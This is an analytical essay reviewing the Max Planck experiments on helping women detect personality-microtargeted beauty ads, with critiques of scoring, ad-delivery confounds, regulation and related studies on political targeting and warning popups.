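# The Max Planck Experiments on Helping People Detect Microtargeted Advertising

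## Why researchers tried to teach people to spot targeted ads

Lorenz-Spreen, Geers and colleagues (2021), in *Boosting people's ability to detect microtargeted advertising*, reported that people became better at recognising ads aimed at their own personality after answering eight questions about how extraverted they were. In the first of two online experiments, participants who answered the questions and then saw their score classed 90% of the ads correctly on average, against 64% in a control group. All the ads sold beauty products. Neither experiment included a political ad, although much of the researchers' concern was about political campaigns, and they named political advertising as a priority for later tests.

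Five of the six authors, among them Philipp Lorenz-Spreen and Stefan Herzog, worked at the Center for Adaptive Rationality, a group at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development in Berlin that studies how people make decisions. The sixth, Stephan Lewandowsky, is a professor of cognitive science at the University of Bristol who had worked for years on misinformation and ways to protect people from it. The experiments' central idea comes from that field.

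### What microtargeting is, and what the authors hold against it

Microtargeting means sending different messages about the same product or candidate to different people, according to personal traits that the sender infers from data. Matching ads to audiences is much older than the internet. Motorcycle magazines carry few cosmetics ads, and television channels rarely show toy commercials once children are in bed. In this older practice, called audience segmentation, the advertiser picks a place where likely buyers gather, and everyone there sees the same ad. A magazine reader can usually guess from the magazine why she is seeing an ad. With microtargeting, two women using the same app can see different pitches for the same lipstick, and neither knows that the other pitch exists.

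The boundary between microtargeting and ordinary targeting is not sharp, since political parties have long divided voters into blocks and sent each block its own leaflets. The preprint *A simple self-reflection intervention boosts the detection of targeted advertising* distinguishes the two by the kind of trait the advertiser uses. Unlike age and gender, partisanship and personality are not easy to observe, so a person has little chance of noticing that an advertiser has used these traits unless someone tells her.

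An advertiser who wants to use personality therefore has to infer it. The usual method starts with people who have taken a personality test and shared a record of their online activity. Researchers find which activity goes with which test scores, then use the pattern to predict the personality of people who never took the test. The review *Citizens Versus the Internet* (Kozyreva, Lewandowsky and Hertwig, 2020) cites a finding that an algorithm with 300 of a person's Facebook likes can predict their personality more accurately than their spouse can. Accuracy here means agreement with the person's own questionnaire answers, so any mistakes people make about themselves carry over into the predictions. *Online reading habits can reveal personality traits* (Simchon and colleagues, 2023) linked personality to another possible source of data, the text that people choose to read.

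The researchers' first objection is the lack of consent. A platform can work out someone's sexual orientation or political views without her knowledge, and an advertiser can then act on the result. They also think that a message built around a person's anxieties goes beyond persuasion and comes close to manipulation. *The Microtargeting Manipulation Machine*, a later set of slides by Lewandowsky, Carrella and colleagues, illustrates this with a 2017 news story about Facebook. According to the story, the company's algorithms could detect when young people felt "worthless" or "insecure". Facebook did not dispute that the technology existed, but said it had never offered it to advertisers.

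Targeted ads pose a further problem in politics, because a candidate can promise one thing to one group and the opposite to another out of public view, and opponents cannot rebut a promise they never saw. This hardly seems to apply to ads for products like lipstick. Better detection also helps least with this problem, because a voter who correctly recognises that an ad is aimed at her still doesn't know what the candidate told everyone else.

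 Put more plainly, hidden contradictions matter a great deal in an election and very little in the sale of cosmetics.

The best-known company in this business was Cambridge Analytica, which worked for Donald Trump's 2016 campaign. According to *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* (Simchon et al., 2024), the company advertised its success at swaying voters by exploiting their psychological vulnerabilities, and it folded in 2018 after several countries opened investigations. Its own advertising is poor evidence that its methods worked.

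The public dislikes the practice too. Several of the researchers helped run a representative survey in Germany, Great Britain and the United States. Respondents mostly accepted personalisation based on age or gender, but many objected when platforms used their political views or sexual orientation. Majorities in all three countries, though only narrowly in the United States, called personalised political advertising unacceptable. Americans were generally more permissive, and most did not mind companies using their personality traits. Views hardly differed between left and right. In *Helpful Customization or Furtive Manipulation*, a statement from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, Lewandowsky therefore predicted that privacy rules would meet with broad approval.

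### The Facebook study that supplied the ads

The ten beauty ads came from *Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion* (Matz, Kosinski and colleagues, 2017). Facebook did not let advertisers select people by personality, so the researchers used likes instead. From a database of Facebook users who had completed a personality questionnaire and shared their likes, they calculated the average extraversion of the people who had clicked each like. "Making People Laugh" was popular with extraverts, and the science-fiction series "Stargate" with introverts. The researchers then asked Facebook to show their ads to British women aged 18 to 40 who were associated with at least one like from a short list.

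A single like is weak evidence of someone's personality. People with the "extraverted" likes scored on average about half a standard deviation above the mean on extraversion, and those with the "introverted" likes only a fifth of a standard deviation below it, so each audience must have included many people of the other type.

Designers made five ads for each type, and 38 judges confirmed that the two sets differed as intended. Each audience saw both sets over seven days. The campaign reached about 3.1 million users and led to 390 purchases.

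| Ads | Audience | Users reached | Purchases | Purchases per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Introverted | Introverted | 762,197 | 121 | 15.9 |
| Introverted | Extraverted | 791,270 | 90 | 11.4 |
| Extraverted | Extraverted | 814,308 | 117 | 14.4 |
| Extraverted | Introverted | 762,218 | 62 | 8.1 |

Users who saw a matching ad were 1.54 times as likely to buy, which meant about 15 purchases per 100,000 people instead of 10. Most of the gap came from the introverted audience, where matching ads sold almost twice as well. Among extraverts, there were 117 purchases with matching ads and 90 with mismatched ones, a difference that chance could plausibly produce. Matching made no difference to clicks.

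Matz and colleagues ran two more campaigns. One promoted a crossword app with ads matched to openness to experience, a trait that separates people who like novelty from people who prefer the familiar. Matching made installs 1.31 times as likely, mainly because of the people low in openness. The other promoted a puzzle game to an audience the researchers judged to be introverted, and a calmer text outperformed the company's usual one by a smaller margin. That campaign had no extraverted audience for comparison, so it is harder to tell whether the calmer text did better because it suited introverts or because it was a better ad for everyone.

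Dean Eckles, Brett Gordon and Garrett Johnson objected in 2018 that these were not properly randomised experiments. Facebook holds an auction each time it shows an ad, and the outcome depends partly on a prediction of how the user will respond, so the people who see an ad are not a random sample of the audience the advertiser selected. If the system showed the party-themed ad to the keenest shoppers among the extraverts and the quieter ad to the keenest shoppers among the introverts, matching ads would sell more even if the wording persuaded nobody. Matz and colleagues replied that Facebook's algorithms were highly unlikely to explain their results. Their purchase result had also held after they controlled statistically for age, but two groups of shoppers can differ in many other ways.

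Later evidence makes the objection look stronger. Burtch, Moakler and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments*, examined 181,890 tests in which advertisers had compared campaigns on the platforms of Meta, Facebook's parent company. Of the differences they measured between the audiences, 22% exceeded a common threshold for a meaningful gap, versus 0.16% in tests that compared an ad with no ad. Most of the researchers work for Meta, and another is Gordon, who had co-written the original objection. Their data come from 2025 and cannot show how uneven delivery was in the beauty campaign, but I would still read the figure of 1.54 as a measure of the combined effect of the ads and Facebook's delivery system.

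 That is useful to an advertiser, but it does not isolate the effect of the wording.

The dispute doesn't undermine the detection experiments, which needed only ads that clearly addressed one type or the other, but it does affect how valuable detection is. Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues cited both sides of the exchange, along with a study in which personality targeting raised engagement without consistently changing attitudes. They based their case instead on the argument that, "whatever the persuasive power of current practices", platforms know far more about their users than users know about the platforms.

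### Regulating, labelling or boosting

Restricting what companies may do with personal data is one way to narrow that gap. The researchers supported regulation but doubted it would be enough. Under the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, platforms need a legal basis for using personal data, and many obtain consent through "dark patterns", such as making the button that gives up privacy the most visible one. Matz and colleagues had found another limit of such rules. They never collected data on any individual, yet anyone who followed a link from an ad shown only to fans of "Stargate" would have unknowingly revealed something about her personality to the advertiser.

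European law has since become stricter on political ads. Regulation 2024/900 has applied in full since 10 October 2025. According to the European Commission, political ads must now carry clear labels and disclose who paid for them, what they cost and, if they were targeted, which audience the sponsor chose. Sponsors may target political ads online only with data collected from the person concerned, who must have given explicit, separate consent to its use for political advertising. The news service EUbusiness reports that profiling may not use sensitive data such as ethnic origin or political opinions. These rules do not cover ads for beauty products.

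Labels are the second option, and platforms had introduced some before 2021. Facebook users could click "Why am I seeing this?" next to an ad, but the explanation was often vague, such as that the advertiser wanted to reach people similar to its customers. Platforms also published libraries of political ads, which helped journalists and researchers more than ordinary users. Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues call this nominal transparency, meaning that the information is available but nobody checks whether people can find, understand or use it. They call transparency effective when it demonstrably enables users to understand what platforms do with their data and to act on that knowledge, which researchers can test. Even a clear and prominent label may not be enough. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* (Carrella, Simchon and colleagues, 2025)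 found that warnings did not remove the advantage of targeted ads.

Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues chose to test a third approach, boosting. A boost improves people's ability to make decisions that serve their own goals, whereas a nudge steers them towards a particular choice, for instance by changing the default setting. Inoculation is a kind of boost that prepares people in advance to recognise and resist a persuasion technique, much as a vaccine prepares the body for an infection. Earlier studies had found that explaining a misleading style of argument to people reduced the influence of misinformation they saw later. The researchers wanted to know whether something similar would work for ads aimed at personality, where people have to recognise that a message matches their own.

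The researchers' main argument for boosting is practical. Labels have to appear inside the platform, so they require its cooperation, while a questionnaire can go on an independent website or a printed flyer and still works when a company redesigns its app. *Boosting the Detection of Microtargeted Advertising*, a poster about the experiments, suggests that the method can also avoid an arms race with advertising technology. That seems too hopeful, because an exercise about extraversion prepares people for ads aimed at extraversion, and an advertiser can switch to another trait or have a language model rewrite the same ad for several traits at once. The researchers partly concede this, writing that a real tool would have to cover the most relevant dimensions.

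The behavioural scientists Nick Chater and George Loewenstein raised a broader objection in 2022. They argued that measures aimed at individuals tend to have small effects and can displace systemic reform by drawing attention and political support away from changes to laws and incentives. Companies that profit from the existing rules then have a reason to promote such measures. The objection could apply here, because the tool works without the platforms' cooperation and doesn't require them to change anything. A platform could advertise a personality quiz while lobbying against limits on profiling.

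Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues wrote their paper before this critique appeared, but the paper partly answers it. They presented boosting as one part of a policy mix and called "a mix of regulation and interventions" based on behavioural science indispensable, so they were not trying to replace regulation. Boosting could still displace regulation, depending on what legislators and voters do once a cheaper remedy is available. The EU went on to restrict political targeting anyway, though a single law cannot show that the risk is absent elsewhere.

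## How the exercise was run, scored and tested

The first experiment compared the complete exercise, consisting of a questionnaire and feedback, with a control group that followed the same steps using a questionnaire on a different topic. The second separated the parts of the exercise to find out which ones people needed.

### Experiment 1, from recruitment to the last ad

Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues recruited 318 women through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and offered each £2 for completing the study. They chose women aged 18 to 40 who lived in the United Kingdom and spoke fluent English, to match the audience of the Facebook beauty campaign. The survey software randomly assigned each woman to the boosted group or the control group.

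Before running the experiment, the researchers preregistered a plan that fixed the hypothesis, the main outcome, the sample size, the criteria for excluding participants and the exact statistical model. This left them little room to choose an analysis afterwards because it made the results look better.

Women in the boosted group began with eight questions from the Big Five Inventory, a standard 44-item personality questionnaire, rating statements about themselves on a five-point scale. UBC Sauder's *Big Five Inventory (BFI)* lists "I see myself as someone who is talkative" as a sample extraversion item. The software then compared each woman's score with norms from 132,515 people who had taken the test online, 91% of them in the United States and the rest in Canada. The norms include an average and standard deviation for each year of age from 21 to 60, so the software could rank a 30-year-old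 against other 30-year-olds. It used the norms for age 21 for younger participants.

On the next screen, a woman above the 50th percentile read "You are extraverted" and a woman below it read "You are introverted". She also saw how many of 100 people her age were more extraverted or introverted than she was, and a short definition of extraversion adapted from Wikipedia. The feedback was truthful. She had to stay on the screen for at least one minute.

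The control group answered nine questions about affinity for technology, meaning how readily a person engages with technical systems, and got feedback in the same format. After the ads, each group completed the questionnaire that the other group had started with, so the researchers had an extraversion score for everyone, which they needed to mark the answers. For the boosted women, the researchers used the same eight answers both to prepare them for the task and to mark their responses.

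Before seeing the ads, the women read that all the ads were designed for women but targeted at different personality types, and that they should identify the ones aimed at them. The instructions did not mention extraversion, so women in the control group had to work out for themselves which personality trait the ads targeted.

Each woman then had three attempts at a comprehension check. She had to choose, from four options, what she would be judging about an ad. The correct answer was whether it was "targeted towards my personality type", and one of the wrong options was "appealing to me". The two are easy to confuse, but a woman can like an ad meant for someone else.

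She then saw the ten ads in random order, each with a picture and a slogan. The five extraverted ads used socially stimulating settings and slogans such as "Love the spotlight". The five introverted ads were quieter, with slogans such as "Beauty isn't always about being on show". For each ad, she answered yes or no to whether it was targeted at her and rated her confidence from 1 to 5.

The researchers excluded 25 women who did not finish, six who failed the comprehension check, two who gave different ages at different points and one who scored exactly at the 50th percentile and so had no type. That left 139 women in the boosted group and 145 in the control group. The published article swaps these two numbers. Subtracting the exclusions it lists for each group gives 139 boosted women, and the supplement's total of 422 control participants across both experiments requires 145 in the first.

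### Scoring one participant

An answer counted as correct if an extravert said yes to an extraverted ad or no to an introverted one, and the reverse for introverts. For example, a participant at the 70th percentile for extraversion would count as an extravert, so yes would be her correct answer to an extraverted ad.

| Slogan | Aimed at | Hannah's answer | Confidence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
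| Love the spotlight | Extraverts | Yes | 5 | Correct |
| Dance like no one's watching (but they totally are) | Extraverts | Yes | 4 | Correct |
| Love the spotlight and feel the moment | Extraverts | Yes | 4 | Correct |
| Bring out your best features and bring on the night | Extraverts | Yes | 3 | Correct |
| Bold characters feel unique | Extraverts | No | 2 | Wrong |
| Beauty doesn't have to shout | Introverts | No | 5 | Correct |
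| Beauty isn't always about being on show | Introverts | No | 4 | Correct |
| Find some time to feel yourself | Introverts | No | 3 | Correct |
| Uncover your natural beauty | Introverts | Yes | 2 | Wrong |
| Indulge your natural beauty | Introverts | Yes | 1 | Wrong |

The slogans are real. The supplement swaps the labels on the two sets, but the article's examples show which is which, as does *Your Digital Personality* (Stillwell, 2020), a set of slides by a co-author of the original ad study. Some of the slogans are near-duplicates, with two containing "Love the spotlight" and two containing "natural beauty". A woman who notices that contrast can sort several ads at once, so ten answers amount to fewer than ten separate tests.

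Hannah's detection accuracy is 70%. If her questionnaire score had put her at the 45th percentile, the researchers would have classed her as an introvert, and her accuracy with the same ten answers would have been 30%. For anyone near the middle, accuracy depends heavily on where the line between introverts and extraverts falls.

Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues separated introverts from extraverts at the midpoint of the norm population. The women in the sample were somewhat more introverted than the norm group, so ranking them against each other instead would have changed some of the results. Of the 422 control participants, 73 would have switched from introvert to extravert. Ranking within the sample always makes about half of the women extraverts, so only about a third of the control participants can have counted as extraverts under the norms.

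The researchers gave three reasons for using North American norms. Earlier studies had found similar levels of extraversion in Britain and the United States, so the norms should suit British women reasonably well. They also argued that being in a study with many introverts does not make a woman respond more to extraverted ads. Finally, they rescored the 73 women's answers as if the women were extraverts. Accuracy fell for 54 of them, rose for six and stayed at 50% for the other 13. The median change was a drop of 40 percentage points, such as from 70% to 30%.

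The re-marking is decent evidence that these women saw themselves as introverts. But it relies on the assumption that people mostly recognise their own type without preparation, and the correct cutoff could be even higher.

Another weakness of accuracy is that it mixes how well a woman can tell the ads apart with how readily she says yes. Someone who says yes to every ad scores 50%, whatever she noticed about them. Hannah leaned slightly towards yes. She said yes to two introverted ads, but with less confidence than she had in any of her correct answers. If she had said yes only when her confidence was at least 3, she would have scored 90%.

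The researchers therefore also used the confidence ratings to calculate the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUC, which separates how well participants told the ads apart from how readily they said yes. Together, the answers and ratings form a ten-step scale from a fully confident no to a fully confident yes. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen ad aimed at the participant sits higher on this scale than one aimed at the other type, with ties counting as half. Hannah was slightly too willing to say yes, but she ranked the ads almost perfectly. Her ads form 25 such pairs, and the ad aimed at her is higher in 23 of them, which gives an AUC of 0.92. Guessing would give about 0.5.

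The women given the boosting exercise also had higher AUCs in both experiments. The exercise must have helped them tell the ads apart, so a change in how readily they said yes cannot explain the whole gain.

### The result of Experiment 1

Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues reported an accuracy of 64% in the control group (95% credible interval 53 to 73) and 90% in the boosted group (85 to 94). The gain was 26 percentage points, with a 95% credible interval of 18 to 35, meaning that the true gain has a 95% probability of lying in that range, given the model and the data.

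Both percentages come from a logistic regression, which works with the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer. With the coefficients from the supplement, the model is roughly:

log-odds of a correct answer = 1.38 + 1.62 × group + person + ad

"Group" is −½ for the control group and +½ for the boosted group. The "person" term allows some women to be better at the task than others, and the "ad" term allows some ads to be easier and the exercise to help more with some ads than with others. For an average woman and an average ad, both terms are zero. To turn log-odds *x* into a probability, one calculates 1/(1 + e^−x^):

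- Control group: 1.38 − 0.81 = 0.57, which converts to 64%.
- Boosted group: 1.38 + 0.81 = 2.19, which converts to 90%.

The odds of a correct answer were therefore about five times as high after the exercise.

These percentages describe a hypothetical average participant, so they differ slightly from the average of the participants' scores. The article's chart of the results includes the share of women at each score, and averaging the scores gives about 82% for the boosted group and 60% for the control group, a gain of about 22 points. These averages are lower because a woman can score at most ten points above the typical boosted participant but as much as fifty below her. The 22-point gain is still large for such a short exercise, and it is a better measure of how many more ads the women got right.

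The chart also shows how unevenly people performed. In the boosted group, 37% of women got all ten ads right, compared with 11% of the control group. A randomly chosen boosted woman had a 78% chance of being more accurate than a randomly chosen control participant (interval 70% to 84%), so the groups overlapped considerably. The model's estimate of how much the gain varied between ads was small, so it is unlikely that one or two easy slogans produced the result.

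The exercise helped both extraverts and introverts, including women whose scores were close to the dividing line. It also seemed to work at every level of education, although only 26 of the 284 women had no more than a secondary school education, so the evidence for that group is limited.

Extraverts gained more than introverts, mainly because moderately extraverted women in the control group did badly and had more room to improve. These women must often have mistaken ads aimed at introverts for ads aimed at them, or failed to recognise the ones aimed at extraverts. Moderately introverted women didn't have this problem. Perhaps many women just above the midpoint think of themselves as introverts until they see a feedback screen, or perhaps the midpoint is a poor place to divide this group.

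### Experiment 2: which part of the exercise mattered

A woman in the boosted group had read a definition of extraversion, answered questions about herself and learned her score, and any of these might have helped her. Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues preregistered three competing explanations for the second experiment:

- **Awareness is enough.** People already know how extraverted they are and only need a hint that the ads play on it. In that case a description of extraversion should work by itself.
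- **People have to reflect on themselves.** A description is too little, but answering questions about their own extraversion leads people to connect the ads with themselves, even if they never see a score. If this is right, warnings and explanations on platforms won't be enough.
- **People need feedback.** They fail to spot the ads because they don't know where they stand relative to others, so neither the description nor the questionnaire should help until they see their score.

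The researchers recruited 638 new participants by the same criteria and kept 544 after exclusions. Before seeing the ads, every woman read a description of either extraversion or affinity for technology. Some women in each condition then also answered the matching questionnaire, which produced four groups in a two-by-two design. The researchers gave feedback only after the ads, to satisfy the participants' curiosity.

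| Description | Questionnaire | Women | Detection accuracy (95% interval) | Simple average of scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | Yes | 153 | 83% (76–88) | about 76% |
| Extraversion | No | 114 | 72% (62–80) | about 67% |
| Technology | Yes | 131 | 67% (57–77) | about 62% |
| Technology | No | 146 | 70% (61–77) | about 65% |

The women who answered the extraversion questionnaire did best. They were 10 percentage points more accurate than those who had only read about extraversion (interval 2 to 20) and 15 points more accurate than those who had answered the technology questionnaire (7 to 25). These differences are a point smaller than the table suggests because the researchers calculated them before rounding.

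Of the 164 women assigned to the technology questionnaire (the control group), 29 did not finish, compared with 16 of the 173 assigned to the extraversion questionnaire. This difference could have biased the 15-point comparison, but it more likely reduced the measured effect than created it. People who give up are probably less attentive on average, so losing more of them should have raised the control group's accuracy.

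On their poster, Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues declared the reflection hypothesis supported and the other two rejected. The case against the feedback hypothesis is fairly good, since the questionnaire helped without any feedback. "Rejected" is too strong for the awareness hypothesis. Women who read about extraversion did about as well as women who read about technology, but a random member of the first group had a 52% chance of beating a random member of the second, with an interval from 43% to 62%, which is compatible with a modest benefit from the description. A longer or better description, perhaps with example ads, might also have worked where a short definition did not.

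The article also calls reflection both necessary and sufficient. It is unclear whether reflection would be sufficient on its own, because every woman who answered the extraversion questionnaire had first read the description of extraversion.

The reflection hypothesis implies that a questionnaire about extraversion should help and one about technology should do little. The most direct test is the model's interaction term, which measures how much larger the advantage of the extraversion material was with a questionnaire than without one. Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues estimated it at 0.72 on the log-odds scale, with an interval from −0.01 to 1.42. The interval only just includes zero, so the data favour the hypothesis but don't settle it. The interaction also seems to have varied quite a lot between ads, and it is hard to estimate precisely with only ten of them. Adding ads might improve the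 estimate as much as adding participants would.

Moderately extraverted women again stood out, because the extraversion questionnaire gave them no advantage over the technology questionnaire. Women in the same range had improved a great deal in Experiment 1, so the researchers concluded that this group seems to need explicit feedback. That would make sense if these women don't think of themselves as extraverts, since answering eight questions without seeing a score would do little to change their minds. However, the subgroups are small, and the finding depends on comparing the two experiments.

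The same problem affects the comparison between 90% accuracy with feedback and 83% without it. The researchers did not randomly assign women to one version or the other. Participants in Experiment 1 also had to spend a minute on the feedback screen, and they read the definition of extraversion after the questionnaire instead of before it. Accuracy in the control groups also differed slightly, at 64% in the first experiment and 67% and 70% in the second. Feedback probably improves accuracy, but measuring by how much would take an experiment that includes both versions.

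## How to judge whether better detection protects people

Higher detection accuracy protects people only if it reflects a real skill, the skill works outside the experiment and on political ads, and people who recognise a targeted ad are then less swayed by it. Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues gathered fairly good evidence on whether the skill is real, but none on whether recognising a targeted ad reduces its influence, which they named as a question for later research.

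### What the score measures

For the boosted women, the questionnaire was the training exercise, and their scores on it also determined which answers counted as correct in the detection task. In Experiment 1, the feedback screen showed them those scores before the task.

Suppose a woman scores at the 55th percentile for extraversion but has always thought of herself as an introvert. Without feedback, she says yes to the five quiet ads and no to the five lively ones, and scores 0%. With feedback, she accepts the label, reverses all her answers and scores 100%. She could tell the two kinds of ad apart equally well both times, and learned only how the researchers had classified her. That is useful if the classification is correct, but if it is wrong, she has become worse at recognising ads that suit her even though her score has gone up.

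Some of this probably happened, since it would explain why moderately extraverted women improved only when they saw their score.

This can't fully explain the benefit, though, because the questionnaire also helped in Experiment 2, where nobody saw a score before the ads. A weaker version of the worry remains, because a participant who has just rated herself as talkative may judge the ads by that answer instead of her usual view of herself, which would bring her judgments closer to the key.

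The gains in AUC don't settle the question either. Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues calculated AUC with the same answer key, so a wrong label distorts it just as much. Hannah, the example participant with an AUC of 0.92, would have had 0.08 if her questionnaire had classified her as an introvert.

A better test would take the answer key from another source, such as a different questionnaire completed weeks earlier or ratings by friends. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, by Carrella and colleagues, shows that this is practical. For two of their three samples, the researchers used personality scores from earlier surveys. They also invited only people in the top or bottom 30% on the relevant trait, which avoids most disputes about how to classify people near the middle.

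### From ten announced ads to an ordinary feed

The women in 2021 were told to look for targeting, but someone scrolling through a feed is usually thinking about something else and has to suspect targeting before looking for it.

No one targeted these women, either. They all saw the same ten ads and judged whom each ad was written for, which is only a clue to whether an advertiser selected them. A company can show a party-themed lipstick ad to everybody, and it can also use personality data to choose the audience for a neutrally worded ad. Lewandowsky and colleagues likewise write of automatic detection that a match between text and reader "may indicate (but does not guarantee)" microtargeting.

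The share of ads that are targeted also matters. Half of the ten ads matched each participant, but targeted ads could be much rarer in a real feed. The illustrative table below assumes that 50 of 1,000 ads are targeted and that a person is equally accurate on targeted and untargeted ads.

| | 64% accuracy | 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted ads she recognises (of 50) | 32 | 45 |
| Untargeted ads she wrongly calls targeted (of 950) | 342 | 95 |
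| Share of her "targeted" verdicts that are right | 9% | 32% |

Even at 90% accuracy, about two thirds of her "targeted" verdicts are wrong, because untargeted ads far outnumber targeted ones. At 82%, the simple average of the boosted women's scores, only 19% of these verdicts would be right. The exercise still helps a lot in this example, cutting false alarms by almost three quarters. But accuracy is a poor guide to usefulness when targeted ads are rare, since someone who never judged an ad to be targeted would be 95% accurate in this feed.

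Covering more traits would make false alarms more common. Suppose a person checks each ad against five traits and wrongly sees a match 10% of the time on each. If the errors are independent, she will flag 41% of untargeted ads.

Nobody has a good figure for the share of ads that are personality-targeted, but in European politics it may be low. According to the University of Amsterdam's *Click, like, vote* (2025), Dutch parties typically used simpler and less accurate targeting than people fear. Repp's *Strategic Use of Microtargeting* found that parties in Germany's 2025 federal election had largely abandoned direct psychographic profiling, and that targeted communication remained effective because platforms' algorithms amplified it. A voter checking ads for wording that suits her personality would find little in such a campaign.

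Finally, the women saw the ads within minutes of the exercise, so the experiments don't show whether the benefit lasts. Other short interventions can have lasting effects. In *Prebunking misinformation techniques in social media feeds*, researchers showed a 19-second video about emotional manipulation to 375,597 Instagram users in the United Kingdom. Users who saw it were 21 percentage points better than controls at identifying manipulation in a news headline, and the effects persisted for five months. That is encouraging, but the video taught a technique that looks the same to every reader. To spot a personality-targeted ad, people also have to remember where they stand on the trait.

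Carmen Dymanus tried a training exercise closer to real conditions before the Dutch election of November 2023. *Boosting political advertising literacy* describes how participants uploaded political ads they came across online. Two thirds of them completed an "ad training" in which they were asked whether a picture was an online political ad and why. The abstract gives no results, and recognising a political ad is easier than recognising that its wording targets a particular reader.

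### Does the skill carry over to politics?

The closest political test is in *Digital campaign competence*, a thesis chapter that Minihold (2024) wrote with three colleagues. It later appeared in the journal *Social Media and Society*, according to the University of Vienna's *Game Over* (2024). The experiment took place in Austria in March 2023. A polling company selected the 553 participants to reflect the population's age and gender.

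Some participants played a game in which they managed a fictional party's campaign, received feedback on their choices and earned badges. Others read a voter guide that presented the same information and looked like an ordinary website with videos. The researchers made two versions of each, one emphasising the risks of data-driven campaigning and the other its benefits. A control group went straight to the questions.

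Everyone then saw a fictitious person's social media profile and rated, on a seven-point scale, how strongly each of five posts targeted that person. Three posts were highly targeted ads. The other two, an ad and an ordinary post, were not tailored to the person.

Minihold expected the game to work best, but guide readers gave the three targeted ads an average rating of about 5.7, compared with 5.6 for game players and 5.4 for the control group. Only the guide's advantage over the control group was statistically reliable. The game's results did not differ clearly from those of the control group or the guide, so the thesis is slightly overstated in describing the guide as better than the game on competence in general. Emphasising risks instead of benefits made no clear difference to detection, although the risk version of the guide was the only one of the four interventions to beat the control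 group on its own.

Neither format improved people's judgements of the two untargeted posts or helped them identify which characteristics, such as age or hobbies, an advertiser had used. People who saw more targeting in the targeted ads also tended to see more of it in the untargeted posts (correlation 0.21). Some of the guide's benefit could therefore come from general suspicion, which mostly produces false alarms in a feed with few targeted ads. The study has no equivalent of the AUC analysis that would separate suspicion from skill.

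The guide's success is compatible with the 2021 finding that a description alone does not help, because the guide was much more than a description. It explained how campaigns collect and use data, and it asked readers to form simple plans that linked a situation to an action, such as checking whether a post is sponsored the next time they see one from a political party. Every guide reader received both the information and these prompts, so the experiment can't show which of them helped. The control group also had nothing comparable to read, whereas the 2021 control groups spent their time on similar material about technology.

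The tasks differed too. The profile showed the Austrian participants everything they needed to know about the fictitious person, and their own personalities were irrelevant. The women in 2021 had to connect an ad with themselves. Both results could easily be right, because people may learn about targeting from a good explanation and still need to think about their own traits before they notice ads aimed at those traits.

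Minihold's experiment in Austria gives some reason to expect that people can learn to recognise political targeting. It does not show that the self-reflection exercise would teach them this, because participants did not complete a personality questionnaire or judge ads aimed at themselves.

### Does recognising an ad make it less persuasive?

Better detection would protect people from microtargeting if it reduced the targeting advantage, which is the gap in persuasiveness between ads that match the recipient and ads that don't. An equal drop in the appeal of all ads would not be enough. If people who had done the exercise rated both matching and mismatched ads 0.2 points lower, they would be harder to persuade in general, but the targeting advantage would be the same as before.

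Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues did not measure persuasion. The closest evidence comes from three studies by Carrella and colleagues, who used a popup to warn people that an ad was probably targeted, rather than teaching them to spot targeted ads.

They chose the ads with a model from *Online reading habits can reveal personality traits* that estimates what kind of person a text appeals to. Simchon and colleagues had built it in two steps. They first gave 1,105 Reddit users a personality questionnaire and trained a language model to predict their scores from their comments. They then used this model to estimate the personalities of 10,050 other users, and trained the final model to predict those estimates from a short story that each user had commented on favourably.

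The model predicts individuals' personalities poorly. Its predictions correlated at 0.13 with the first model's estimates, but on average at only 0.05 with the questionnaire scores of 939 of the original participants. The correlation with questionnaire scores was 0.10 for openness to experience, which means that the model accounted for about 1% of the differences between people on that trait. For extraversion it was zero, so a warning tool built on this model would have been useless against the extraversion-based targeting in the 2021 experiments.

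The model did better at sorting ads. Simchon and colleagues applied it to more than 1,500 political ads that had run on Facebook in Britain, then asked 50 people to judge 20 ads with very high predicted openness and 20 with very low predicted openness. The judges' ratings agreed with the model's predictions. Carrella and colleagues used the model only to sort ads, since they already knew how open their participants were.

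Each participant saw the text of 15 political ads, without images or the advertiser's name. Ten of the ads matched the participant's level of openness, and five did not. Five of the matching ads were each covered by a popup until the participant closed it. In the later studies, the popup contained a message that the ad appeared to be "written in a style tailored to appeal to you" and was probably a result of psychological microtargeting. Participants rated each ad on several five-point scales, with statements such as "I would click on this link after seeing the ad".

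For Study 2a, the researchers improved the instructions, presented the popup as coming from a browser extension, and removed government advice such as Covid-19 guidance, where a warning might seem out of place. Study 2b repeated Study 2a with people who had never taken part in the team's microtargeting research.

| | Study 1 | Study 2a | Study 2b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 666 | 432 | 669 |
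| Mean rating, non-targeted ads | 2.47 | 2.59 | 2.65 |
| Mean rating, targeted ads | 2.68 | 2.74 | 2.84 |
| Mean rating, targeted ads with popup | 2.66 | 2.71 | 2.76 |
| Targeting advantage | 0.215 | 0.149 | 0.171 |
| Effect of popup (95% interval) | −0.026 (−0.097 to 0.044) | −0.033 (−0.106 to 0.039) | −0.063 (−0.126 to −0.001) |

The last two rows come from the researchers' regression model, so they differ slightly from the gaps between the means. Targeted ads were more persuasive in all three studies, even with a warning. The popup's effect was statistically distinguishable from zero only in Study 2b, and barely so.

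Carrella and colleagues went further and concluded that the popup's effect was practically equivalent to zero. They counted any effect smaller than 0.126 points as negligible, a default margin equal to a tenth of the standard deviation of the ratings. That margin is large relative to the targeting advantage: 59% of it in Study 1, 85% in Study 2a and 74% in Study 2b. By the same standard, the advantage in Study 2a is itself only slightly more than negligible. A popup could have removed more than half of the targeting advantage and still, with a large enough sample, have been judged practically equivalent to zero.

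The researchers had the same problem when they calculated how likely their studies were to detect an effect. The smallest effect they considered of interest was a 5% reduction in the ratings of targeted ads, or about 0.14 points. The three studies were very likely to detect a reduction that large, but it would have eliminated most of the targeting advantage.

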